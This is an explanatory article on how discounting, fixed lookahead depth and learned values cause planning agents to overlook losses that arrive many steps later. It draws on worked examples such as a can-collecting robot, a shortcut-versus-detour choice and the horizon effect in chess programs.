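# Delayed effects and planning horizons: when an AI agent overlooks consequences that appear many steps later

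## Background: decisions, values and delayed consequences

An AI agent's planning horizon is the range of future steps whose consequences can influence its choice of action. If a loss falls beyond that horizon, or so late within it that it counts for little, the agent may take a smaller gain now and cause the loss later, even if its designers included that loss in its objective. Researchers study this problem mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards, and in planning, where an agent computes its actions from a model of its surroundings. Much of what they know comes from mathematics and small simulated worlds, because in a simulation an experimenter can set exactly when a loss occurs and check whether it changed the agent's choice.

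### A robot with two battery levels

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at every step. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The process has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also return to base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the robot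 receives a reward of −3.

Under the Markov condition, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If an action has started something that will end badly and the description leaves this out, the eventual loss looks random, and no learning method can reliably trace it to its cause.

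A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour, a mapping from each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole sequence of rewards, and that number is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward or loss that arrives d steps later is multiplied by γ^d. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) numbers the steps this way. Sutton and Barto count the immediate reward as one step away, so a reward they count as d steps away is multiplied by γ^(d−1).

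According to Murphy's overview, discounting serves to keep the return finite when the interaction never ends and to favour reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still contribute substantially to the return.

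An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter shows how γ can determine which action is better. One action gives a reward of 1 now and 0 on the next step, while the other gives 0 now and 2 on the next step. Both then lead back to the start. The first action is better at γ = 0, the second is better at γ = 0.9, and they tie at γ = 0.5.

### How a late reward travels back to an early action

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent follows the policy. A Q-value is the expected discounted return from taking a given action in a given state and then following a specified policy, here the optimal one. To act optimally, an agent with correct Q-values only has to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

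Computing them relies on a simple fact about returns. The return from now on equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step on. Applied to Q-values, this gives the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) ← E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over the possible next states. Every estimate starts at zero, and the update is repeated for all states and actions until the estimates converge.

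Sutton and Barto leave the robot's numbers open, so suppose that a search yields 2 cans on average and a wait yields 1. A search on a high battery leaves it high half the time and drains it to low the other half. A search on a low battery succeeds one time in five and otherwise ends in a rescue, which makes its expected immediate reward 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2. With γ = 0.9 the estimates develop like this:

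| Sweep | High: search | High: wait | Low: search | Low: wait | Low: recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.35 | 2.80 | −0.38 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 0.75 | 2.71 | 3.02 |
| Final | 13.79 | 13.41 | 10.17 | 12.17 | 12.41 |

After one sweep, each entry is just the immediate reward, and waiting has the highest value when the battery is low. Recharging earns no immediate reward, and its value exceeds that of waiting only in the third sweep, after the updates have carried back the reward for cans collected in later searches on a full battery. If γ were 0, the first row would be the final one, and a robot with a low battery would wait forever.

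A late loss moves backwards in the same way. For example, a corridor might have four forward moves and no other choices, with a loss of 8 on the last move and no loss or reward on the others. With γ = 0.9, the first sweep sets the last move's Q-value to −8 and leaves the other three at zero. The second sweep gives the move before it −7.2, the third gives the move before that −6.48, and the fourth gives the opening move −5.83. Until the fourth sweep, the opening move has the same estimate as a harmless one.

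### Planning with a model and acting on learned values

The robot table was computed entirely from known probabilities, without the robot ever moving. This is an example of planning, which means computing a policy from a model. A model is anything that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) first divides reinforcement learning algorithms into model-based and model-free methods. Model-based methods use a model, which they may have to learn first. Among model-free methods, value-based methods estimate the optimal value function and derive the policy from it, while policy optimisation methods adjust the policy directly.

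Planning until the computed values stop changing is rarely possible outside small worlds. Sutton and Barto give three conditions for it: the agent must know the dynamics accurately, it must have enough computing power, and the states must have the Markov property. Backgammon meets the first and third, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimated that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. A practical planner therefore often simulates forward from the current state for a limited number of steps, called the lookahead depth k. At the end of the simulation, it may or may not add a terminal value, which estimates all later return.

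A model-free agent learns its Q-values from experience. In Q-learning, the most common textbook method of this kind, the agent takes an action, observes the reward and the next state, and moves its old estimate towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. This is the Bellman update with one observed transition in place of the average over all possible ones. In the corridor, the first complete run changes only the estimate for the last move, and the loss takes at least four runs to affect the estimate for the opening move. It takes many more if the transitions are random or the agent changes its estimates only a little each time.

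An agent that chooses actions by their stored Q-values can act optimally over the long run without looking ahead at the moment of choice. As Sutton and Barto explain, correct optimal values already include the reward consequences of all later behaviour, so the agent only needs to pick the action with the highest value. It can choose badly if the stored values are wrong. A planner with a perfect model avoids that problem but has to stop simulating somewhere.

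Many systems combine simulation with learned values. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested planners with perfect models that simulated nine steps ahead, and most of these planners also used Q-values that a separate model-free agent had learned by trial and error. Such an agent can overlook a loss because of either its simulation or its learned values.

### What counts as a delayed effect

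A delayed effect is a consequence of an action that appears in the state or the reward only some steps later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact immediately after the action but is broken two steps later, though the agent has done nothing further to break it.

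A delayed reward signal differs from a delayed effect because the harm has already happened when the penalty arrives. Suppose the agent knocks the vase over and it shatters at once, but a supervisor deducts the points only at the end of the shift. For an agent that learns from rewards, the two cases pose much the same problem, since the loss follows the action after the same number of steps and the Bellman update has to carry it back equally far. But the cases differ for any method that compares states of the world. A comparison on the next step would reveal the shattered vase, while the vase on the belt would still be whole.

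Researchers do not always define delayed effects this way. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) use the term for any long gap between an influential action and its outcome, and they identify two causes. Sometimes the outcome depends on further actions. For example, picking up a key is useful only if the agent later opens the door. In other tasks, what the agent does in the meantime has little effect, and the outcome just becomes visible late, which psychologists call delayed reinforcement. The agent then has to disregard a long series of irrelevant decisions, which is hard because most methods for assigning credit use closeness in time as a guide and so reinforce whatever the agent did shortly before the outcome.

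Pignatelli and colleagues also distinguish delay from sparsity, which other authors often conflate. When effects are delayed, an agent's actions may constantly produce outcomes that arrive late, whereas with sparse rewards most actions have hardly any influence on the outcome. They add that researchers have no agreed way to diagnose whether a task contains delayed effects, which is a good reason to work with constructed examples, where the delay is known from the start.

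### The shortcut and the detour

Most of what follows uses one example, in which an agent chooses between a shortcut and a detour. The shortcut gains 1 now and causes a loss of 10 that arrives d steps later, while the detour gains 0 and causes no loss. All other rewards are zero, and the agent cannot prevent the loss once it enters the shortcut. The task lasts longer than d steps, so the return includes the loss. For instance, a delivery robot might save a little time by driving over a cable whose damaged insulation fails later in the day. Judged by the plain sum of gains and losses, the shortcut is worth −9 and the detour 0, whatever the value of d.

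If designers left the loss out of the agent's reward, something else has to discourage the shortcut, such as a side-effect penalty. This is a term subtracted from the task reward in proportion to how much the agent changes its surroundings compared with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. It is meant to discourage damage that the task reward doesn't cover, like breaking a vase on the shortest path, while still allowing changes the task requires, like breaking eggs for an omelette (both examples are from Krakovna and colleagues).

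The loss of 10 can fail to register in the agent's choice in four ways:

1. The agent weights it too lightly. The loss is in the calculation, but after discounting over d steps it no longer outweighs the gain of 1.
2. It lies beyond the lookahead depth. A planner that simulates k steps and adds no terminal value stops before the loss arrives, and its calculation contains only the gain.
3. The agent has learned it inaccurately. Its stored Q-value for the shortcut is too high, because the loss has not yet worked its way back from the step where it occurred, or because the agent has seen too few examples.
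4. The penalty meant to catch it compares the wrong moments. It checks the surroundings one step after the action, when the cable still works, and finds little or nothing to charge for. The basic form of attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty that Turner and colleagues proposed, has a weakness of this kind.

Fixing one of these problems may not help with another. Raising γ to 1 does not help a planner whose simulation ends before step d. Simulating further does not help if discounting makes the loss smaller than the gain, and more training data does not fix a penalty based on the cable's condition at too early a step.

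## How the discount factor weighs late consequences

In the shortcut and detour example, the shortcut has a discounted value of 1 − 10γ^d and the detour has a value of 0, so the agent takes the detour only if 10γ^d is greater than 1.

### The longest delay that still deters the agent

Solving that condition for d gives d < ln 10 / ln(1/γ). The table shows the largest whole number of steps that satisfies it for three discount factors.

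| γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Longest delay at which the agent avoids the shortcut | Discounted size of the loss if it arrives at the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 | 3.7 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 574 | 3.7 |

With γ = 0.9, a loss of 10 counts as 1.09 if it is 21 steps away and 0.98 if it is 22 steps away. The extra step changes the agent's choice, although the damage is the same.

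The last column shows why the effective horizon is not a cut-off. A loss that arrives at the effective horizon keeps more than a third of its weight, so a large loss can still outweigh a gain of 1. The longest delay at which a loss still deters the agent depends on the size of the loss as well as on γ. When γ is close to 1, this delay is roughly the effective horizon multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of loss to gain. At γ = 0.9, a loss of 2 deters the agent for up to 6 steps and a loss of 1,000 for up to 65. Making the loss a hundred times larger, from 10 to 1,000, only about triples the delay.

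The formula 1/(1−γ) is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² and so on. Zurek and Chen (2023), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs*, describe the discounted return as dominated by the rewards of the first 1/(1−γ) steps. This is a fair description for a steady stream of equal rewards, since about 63 to 65 per cent of the total weight falls within those steps at the discount factors in the table, but it is a poor guide to a single large loss.

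A designer who knows the delay can solve the condition for γ. For the agent to avoid the shortcut, γ must be above 0.977 if the loss comes after 100 steps and above 0.9977 if it comes after 1,000 steps.

### Harm that continues

Some damage doesn't end after one step. If an action causes a harm of c on every step from step d onwards, its discounted total is

cγ^d + cγ^(d+1) + cγ^(d+2) + … = cγ^d / (1−γ).

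The agent treats this endless harm as a single loss of c/(1−γ) at step d. A higher γ therefore gives the harm more weight because it reduces the discount for the delay and increases the number of harmful steps that add substantially to the loss.

Suppose the shortcut still gains 1 but causes a harm of 0.1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, this harm is equivalent to a single loss of 10 when it begins, so the agent again avoids the shortcut only if the harm begins within 229 steps. At γ = 0.996, the equivalent loss is 25 and the limit rises to 803 steps. At γ = 0.9, the equivalent loss is only 1, so the agent takes the shortcut even if the harm begins on the next step, although the undiscounted harm grows without limit.

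### The length of a step

The effect of a discount factor depends on how long each step lasts. Suppose the cable fails three hours after the delivery robot drives over it. If the robot makes one decision per minute, the delay is 180 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the robot takes the detour. If an engineer changes the rate to one decision per second and leaves γ at 0.99, the delay becomes 10,800 steps, the discounted loss is practically zero, and the robot drives over the cable.

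To keep the agent's preferences the same when each step is split into m parts, the engineer has to replace γ with γ^(1/m), so that m new steps together discount by as much as one old step. For the change from minutes to seconds, 0.99^(1/60) is about 0.99983. The longest delay is then about 13,746 seconds, or 229 minutes, as before. Rewards that accrue on every step need rescaling too. A harm of c per minute must become roughly c/60 per second, or the agent would count it about sixty times over.

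### When a higher discount factor stops changing the choice

For any fixed delay, the agent avoids the shortcut once γ is high enough, and raising γ further doesn't change its choice. Similar thresholds exist more generally. A policy is Blackwell-optimal, a term that goes back to David Blackwell's work in 1962, if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In the shortcut example it is 10^(−1/d), the value at which the two routes tie.

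Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell discount factor below 1. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are equal either everywhere or at only finitely many points. Because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, one of these crossing points must be the last before 1. By the same reasoning, the discount factors from 0 to 1 fall into finitely many ranges, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes.

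Below the last crossing, however, a higher γ can make the choice worse. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions:

- The first action earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards.
- The second earns 0, then 6, then −8, so its value is 6γ − 8γ².
- The third earns 0, then 8/3, then −16/9.

The first action is best for γ below 0.25, the second between 0.25 and 0.5, and the first again above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0.2 gives the 6 little weight. At γ = 0.4 it gives the 6 enough weight to favor the second action, but does not yet give the 8 enough weight to reject it. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.4 to make the agent more careful would therefore make it choose the action with the negative total. The third action matters only at γ = 0.75, where it ties with the first. An agent using exactly that value might pick it, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75, although the first action is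 already optimal from 0.5. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the optimum can alternate between two policies any number of times, at any chosen values of γ.

### Why a few states can require a very high discount factor

If rewards can take any value, the Blackwell discount factor can be arbitrarily close to 1 even with only a few states. For example, if a gain of 1 is followed one step later by a loss of 1.001, the sum is negative, but the agent refuses the gain only if γ exceeds 1/1.001, or about 0.999. A smaller difference between the gain and the loss raises the threshold further. Any general bound therefore requires a limit on how finely the numbers in the problem can vary. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, assume integer rewards with absolute value at most W and transition probabilities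 that are multiples of 1/M.

Small probabilities can have the same effect even when the rewards are simple. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of states that ends in a trap. In a version with four states and M = 10, an agent that maximises reward starts in the first state, where it can either stay put and receive nothing or take a reward of 1. Each time it takes the reward, it has a 1 in 10 chance of moving to the second state. From there it moves to the third with probability 1 in 10 and otherwise returns to the first, and the third state leads to the trap in the same way. In the trap, the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step, forever.

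Taking the gain once thus carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a permanent harm that begins three steps later. By the formula for lasting harm, the expected loss is 0.001γ³/(1−γ), which exceeds the gain only when γ is above roughly 0.9990. This requires an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps, even though the trap is never more than three moves away. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the expected loss is about 0.1, so it takes the gain every time and is certain to end up in the trap eventually. Each additional state in the chain makes the required effective horizon about ten times longer, so with 20 states it would be around 10¹⁹ steps.

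The effect can occur without randomness, though randomness makes it much stronger. Allamigeon and colleagues also construct deterministic chains in which the gap between the Blackwell discount factor and 1 shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of the number of states.

The known upper bounds give a value of γ that is high enough for every problem of a given size. For n states, the bound that Allamigeon and colleagues prove is, in terms of the effective horizon,

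1/(1−γ) ≤ 1 + 4 · W · M^(n−1) · B,

where B is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1 items (10 when n = 4). Applied to the four-state trap, the successive bounds compare as follows:

| Basis | Effective horizon that guarantees the Blackwell-optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound | about 10⁹¹ steps |
| Gaubert and colleagues' bound | about 10¹¹ steps |
| Allamigeon and colleagues' bound | about 40,000 steps |
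| Exact solution of the example | about 1,000 steps |

Three years of work have made the bound much tighter, and the trap example shows that its factor M^(n−1) cannot be improved. The remaining gap comes mostly from the binomial coefficient. But the bound still grows exponentially with the number of states, so it is of little use for choosing γ in a large task. It covers the worst problem of that size, and a far lower γ may be enough for a particular task. Gaubert and colleagues also note that the number of iterations standard solution methods need grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ). An agent that learns from experience also needs more data when γ is very high. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) call any planning horizon below the Blackwell discount factor shallow, but they add that with limited data a higher γ often does not give a better policy.

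### A test of four discount factors

Experiments that vary only γ show how abruptly an agent's behaviour can change. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) reports one on tasks in which the agent cannot see the true state. The agent can take noisy observations for as long as it likes, with a penalty for each, and the episode ends when it commits to an answer. The paper compares a planner that considers only penalties and rewards with one that also receives a bonus for the amount by which it expects an observation to reduce its uncertainty. This bonus comes from expected free energy, a quantity used in active inference, which treats perception and action as forms of statistical inference.

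Cooper and Velasquez ran both planners for 500 episodes on each of three tasks at γ = 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1.0. The Diagnosis task has four possible conditions and two tests. Each test is 80 per cent accurate and gives a reward of −1, while a correct answer gives 10 and a wrong one −50. In the Bandit task, the agent looks for the best of four options. Each inspection is 80 per cent accurate and gives a reward of −0.5, while the right choice gives 10 and a wrong one 1. The third task, Tiger, has two states and only one kind of observation.

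| γ | Diagnosis: success with bonus | Diagnosis: success without | Difference (points) | Bandit: success with bonus | Bandit: success without | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.4% | 88.0% | −1.6 | 59.2% | 64.0% | −4.8 |
| 0.95 | 89.2% | 88.2% | +1.0 | 60.4% | 63.4% | −3.0 |
| 0.99 | 97.2% | 90.2% | +7.0 | 85.6% | 63.6% | +22.0 |
| 1.0 | 97.4% | 89.6% | +7.8 | 86.2% | 70.0% | +16.2 |

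The advantage of the bonus depends on the agent continuing to observe. At γ = 0.9 and 0.95, the planner with the bonus made about six tests on Diagnosis and two inspections on Bandit, almost the same as its rival. At 0.99, it made about ten tests and five inspections. On Tiger, both planners succeeded in at least 99 per cent of episodes at every γ. Cooper and Velasquez call performance robust across these discount factors in the main text, but they write in the appendix that discounting erases the advantage on Diagnosis and Bandit, and the figures support this.

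They explain the result by saying that heavy discounting cuts the effective horizon below the number of observations the agent needs. This cannot be quite right, because the effective horizon at γ = 0.95 is 20 steps, and five inspections were enough on Bandit. A more likely explanation is that discounting makes the reward worth less the longer the agent waits. An agent that expects to choose correctly 60 per cent of the time on Bandit can commit now for an expected reward of 6.4. Postponing that reward by one step reduces its value by 0.64 at γ = 0.9 and 0.32 at γ = 0.95, but only 0.06 at γ = 0.99, in addition to the 0.5 deducted for the inspection. When the benefit of one more inspection is small, the loss from discounting can be enough to make the agent commit instead.

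With 500 episodes per planner, the two large differences at γ = 0.99 are well beyond what chance would produce, but the small ones at 0.9 and 0.95 are not. No values were tested between 0.95 and 0.99, so the change could happen anywhere in that range. On Diagnosis at γ = 0.99, the extra tests used up nearly all of the benefit of the higher success rate, and the average reward was −1.56 with the bonus and −1.65 without it. The sweep shows that a seemingly small change in γ can remove behaviour whose benefit comes later. It does not measure how often agents cause late damage, because the tasks contain a delayed benefit (a better-informed answer) but no delayed harm.

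### Preference or computational setting

Whether a discounting agent has made a mistake depends on why its designers chose that γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that in some applications γ expresses how much the decision maker prefers early rewards to late ones, while in others it is an artificial parameter that helps an algorithm work. The planning discount, which the agent uses to compute its choices, can therefore differ from the evaluation discount, which people use to judge the result. With γ = 0.9 and a loss 30 steps away, the shortcut is worth +0.58. If the designers also use a discount of 0.9 per step to judge the result, the agent has chosen correctly. If they care about the undiscounted sum, it has accepted a result of −9 because of a setting that was not meant to express their values.

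The computational reason for discounting is that it makes Bellman updates converge. When γ is below 1, each sweep of updates shrinks the gap between any two sets of value estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so errors in the starting estimates die out. Reducing them to a tenth takes at most 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 230 at γ = 0.99. These are the delay thresholds from the shortcut example, rounded up, because late losses and old errors are both multiplied by γ at each step. Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, note that without a discount factor the updates need not converge in this way. Whether they do then depends on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

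Some researchers therefore discount even when their real objective is undiscounted. Zurek and Chen want the highest average reward per step over an endless run. To get within about ε of the best average, they solve a discounted problem with γ = 1 − ε/H, where H measures how much the starting state can affect the total reward after the long-run average is subtracted. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, γ would be 0.99. They choose γ to reach the accuracy they want, not to model impatience. Their guarantee assumes, roughly, that the agent can always get back from one recurring state to another, which it can't do in the four-state trap.

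The long-run average can also miss consequences. Over an endless run, a single gain of 1 and a single loss of 10 both average out to zero, so the shortcut and the detour tie. A Blackwell-optimal policy takes the detour because it must be optimal at discount factors just below 1, where the loss still counts. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to break another kind of tie. In one of its examples, two policies always succeed and earn the same undiscounted reward, but one more often needs an extra step. With γ slightly below 1, the policy that tends to finish sooner has the higher value.

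## What a fixed lookahead depth leaves out

A discounting agent gives a late loss less weight, but the weight never reaches zero. A planner that simulates k steps and then stops gives full weight to every reward within those steps and none to anything later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, define such a planner's estimate for action a in state s as

Q̃ₖ(s, a) = max [ r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁ ].

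Here r₀ is the reward for a itself, and the maximum is over the actions that follow a. The planner takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties by a fixed preference.

By this definition, k is the number of rewards in the sum, so a planner with k = 1 considers only the immediate reward. Wang and colleagues depart from this definition in one place, where they prove that a planner with k = 1 can succeed while an agent that scores each step separately earns nothing. The planner in their proof adds up two rewards, the immediate one and the next, so it has k = 2 by the definition above. All values of k below follow that definition.

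In the shortcut example, the sum includes the loss only if d is at most k − 1. With k = 5, the shortcut's estimate is −9 if the loss arrives after 4 steps and +1 if it arrives after 5. The second estimate would still be +1 if the loss were a million. Under discounting, however, a larger loss deters the agent at longer delays.

A planner with a fixed lookahead depth k can also discount the rewards within that depth by a factor of γ per step. The shorter of the two limits then determines how distant a loss can be and still deter the planner. With γ = 0.99 and k = 10, the planner ignores any loss more than 9 steps away, although with discounting alone, a loss of 10 would still deter it at much longer delays.

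Simulating one more step can also make a choice worse. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one of three actions earns 1 immediately and another earns 0, then 6, then −8. A planner that simulates one step (k = 1) correctly takes the first. With k = 2, it counts the 6 but not the −8 and takes the second. With k = 3, it returns to the first.

### Replanning after every step

Planners with a limited depth rarely carry out a whole plan. In receding-horizon control, the agent plans k steps ahead, takes the first step, observes the new state and plans again. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (De-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Richalet and colleagues' work on industrial process control in the late 1970s. Measuring the state after each action corrects for prediction errors. Replanning also moves the window forward, so a later plan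 eventually covers a loss that was beyond the first plan's horizon.

That helps only if the agent can still do something about the loss by then. Suppose the shortcut's loss arrives at step 20, k is 5, and the agent can now turn back, which gives a reward of −2 but avoids the loss. At step t the planner counts the rewards from t to t + 4, so it first counts the loss at step 16. If the agent can still turn back at step 16, it does so and ends with −1 instead of −9, which is still slightly worse than the detour. If the last opportunity to turn back comes at step 15, the agent doesn't take it, because the planner counts the −2 but not yet the loss. By step 16, when the planner counts the loss, the agent can no longer avoid it.

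More generally, if step L is the last point at which the agent can still avoid the loss, replanning prevents the loss only when the lookahead depth k is at least d − L + 1. The simulation only has to cover the steps from L to the loss, which may be far fewer than the whole delay d. If the first step is irreversible, as in the original example, L is 0 and the planner needs k = d + 1, the same depth it would need without replanning.

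Some safety methods therefore check whether the agent can still reach a safe state instead of searching for the harm. A robot that always keeps enough distance to brake, for example, does not need to foresee a collision far in advance. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) use a shield, a program that checks each action the agent proposes. The shield predicts the next state and then simulates a backup policy from there, such as braking as hard as possible. If the backup policy would no longer bring the robot safely to rest, the shield replaces the action.

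This guarantee requires a perfect deterministic model and a list of unsafe states. It would not automatically protect the cable from the delivery robot, because stopping the robot does not repair the insulation. The shield would block the shortcut only if its simulation ran until the cable failed, as a long enough inaction rollout would, or if its definition of a safe resting state excluded damaged cables.

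### The horizon effect in chess

Searching to a fixed depth caused problems for early chess programs. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) named the problem the horizon effect and attributed it to an interaction between the rules for ending the search and the static evaluation function, which scores a position without searching further. This function gives the program a terminal value, often based on counting pieces, but that value can be badly wrong if the search stops in the middle of an exchange or just before a capture.

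ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* shows an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. Any human player can see that Black's pawns will capture the white bishop on a4, but early programs searched only about three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player). Such a program may try to save a piece it can't save. In Tony Marsland's 1992 description, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, the program inserts delaying moves until the inevitable loss falls beyond its maximum search depth.

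Moves that only delay a loss can make the total loss larger. Suppose a chess program searches six half-moves ahead and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. Sacrificing a rook would postpone the queen's loss to the eighth, beyond the search depth. With the usual values of 9 for a queen and 5 for a rook, the search scores the sacrifice at −5 and every other move at −9. The program gives up the rook and then loses the queen as well, for a total of −14.

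A fixed depth can therefore also give the agent a reason to sacrifice reward to move a loss out of its calculation. Suppose an agent with k = 5 faces an unavoidable loss of 10 four steps from now. It can give up 2 to postpone the loss by one step, but only when the loss is four steps away. Its calculated total is −10 if it does nothing and −2 if it postpones the loss, so it postpones. On the next step the loss is again four steps away, and the agent postpones it again. After five postponements it has given up 10, as much as the loss itself, which is still to come. Replanning makes matters worse here because each time the agent plans, it treats the loss as avoidable for 2. An agent that discounts at γ = 0.9 and has no cut-off would value the one-step delay at only 0.66 and refuse to give up 2 for it.

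The effect also has a positive form, in which a program immediately takes a gain that it could have taken later, often to better effect. A common remedy for both forms is quiescence search, which continues through captures and checks until the position is calm enough to score. This makes the errors rarer, but the extended search also has to stop somewhere, so it can still miss a slow threat in a position that looks calm.

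### How much a planner can lose

Wang and colleagues give a lower bound on the damage that truncation can do in the worst case. For an episode of H steps in which no single reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, they construct environments where a planner with depth k falls short of the best possible return by at least

R_max · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

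The proof divides the episode into segments of k + 1 steps. At the start of each segment, the agent chooses between a good path and a decoy. Both paths give zero reward for the first k steps. On the last step, the good path gives R_max and the decoy gives nothing, and then both lead to the start of the next segment. When choosing, the planner adds up k zeros for either path, and its tie-breaking rule favours the decoy. One step later, the segment's last reward is within its lookahead depth, but it can no longer switch paths. The planner therefore earns nothing over the episode, while the best policy earns R_max in each of the ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ segments.

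With horizon H = 21 and lookahead depth k = 4, there are 20/5 = 4 segments. The agent chooses at steps 0, 5, 10 and 15, and the good path gives rewards at steps 4, 9, 14 and 19. At step 0 the planner adds up the rewards for steps 0 to 3, so it misses the good path's first reward by one step. The gap is 4 · R_max.

The tie rule simplifies the proof, but the result doesn't depend on it. Suppose instead that each shortcut gains 1 immediately and loses 10 four steps later, while each detour is worth 0. The planner then strictly prefers the shortcut every time and finishes with −36. The bound for R_max = 10 is 40.

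Wang and colleagues conclude that the worst-case gap grows in proportion to H/(k + 1). This describes their construction accurately, but other environments are worse. Suppose the agent makes a single irreversible choice at the first step. Both paths give zero reward for k steps, after which one gives R_max on every remaining step and the other continues to give nothing. The gap is then (H − k) · R_max. For H = 21, the two constructions compare as follows:

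| Lookahead depth k | Gap with repeated choices (Wang and colleagues) | Gap after one irreversible choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 · R_max | 20 · R_max |
| 4 | 4 · R_max | 17 · R_max |
| 9 | 2 · R_max | 12 · R_max |
| 19 | 1 · R_max | 2 · R_max |

Increasing the lookahead depth k from 4 to 9 halves the first gap but reduces the second by less than a third. If one early choice determines everything that follows, a moderate increase in depth may help very little.

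### Adding a terminal value

The usual repair is to add a terminal value. With discounting, the planner then computes

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) rₖ₋₁ + γ^k V̂(sₖ),

where sₖ is the state in which the simulation stops and V̂ is the terminal value. If V̂ is exact, every depth gives the optimal choice, even k = 1.

For the shortcut with a loss after 20 steps, γ = 0.99 and k = 5, the simulation stops 15 steps before the loss, so the correct terminal value is −10 · 0.99¹⁵, or −8.60. Multiplied by γ⁵ and added to the gain of 1, it gives the shortcut a value of −7.18, and the agent takes the detour. A much cruder estimate would also work here, since any terminal value below −1.05 makes the total negative. But if V̂ comes from an agent that has never experienced the loss, it may be zero, in which case the planner chooses the shortcut again.

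The factor γ^k limits the loss from a wrong estimate. If V̂ is never off by more than B, the planner's estimate of any plan's value is off by at most Bγ^k, because the planner multiplies V̂ by γ^k. The planner may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best plan, each by that amount, so the chosen plan is worse than the best by at most 2Bγ^k. Banerjee and colleagues prove this bound for their planner, with an additional term for the possibility that the search misses the best plan. The bound covers one choice followed by optimal behaviour. An agent that makes such an error at every step can lose up to 2Bγ^k/(1 − γ) in total.

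The bound falls more slowly with lookahead depth when γ is closer to 1. With B = 5, increasing k from 5 to 9 lowers the bound for one choice from 5.9 to 3.9 at γ = 0.9, but only from 9.5 to 9.1 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, greater depth doesn't lower the bound unless the terminal value estimate also becomes more accurate. Agents that give late losses nearly full weight therefore depend heavily on an accurate terminal value estimate.

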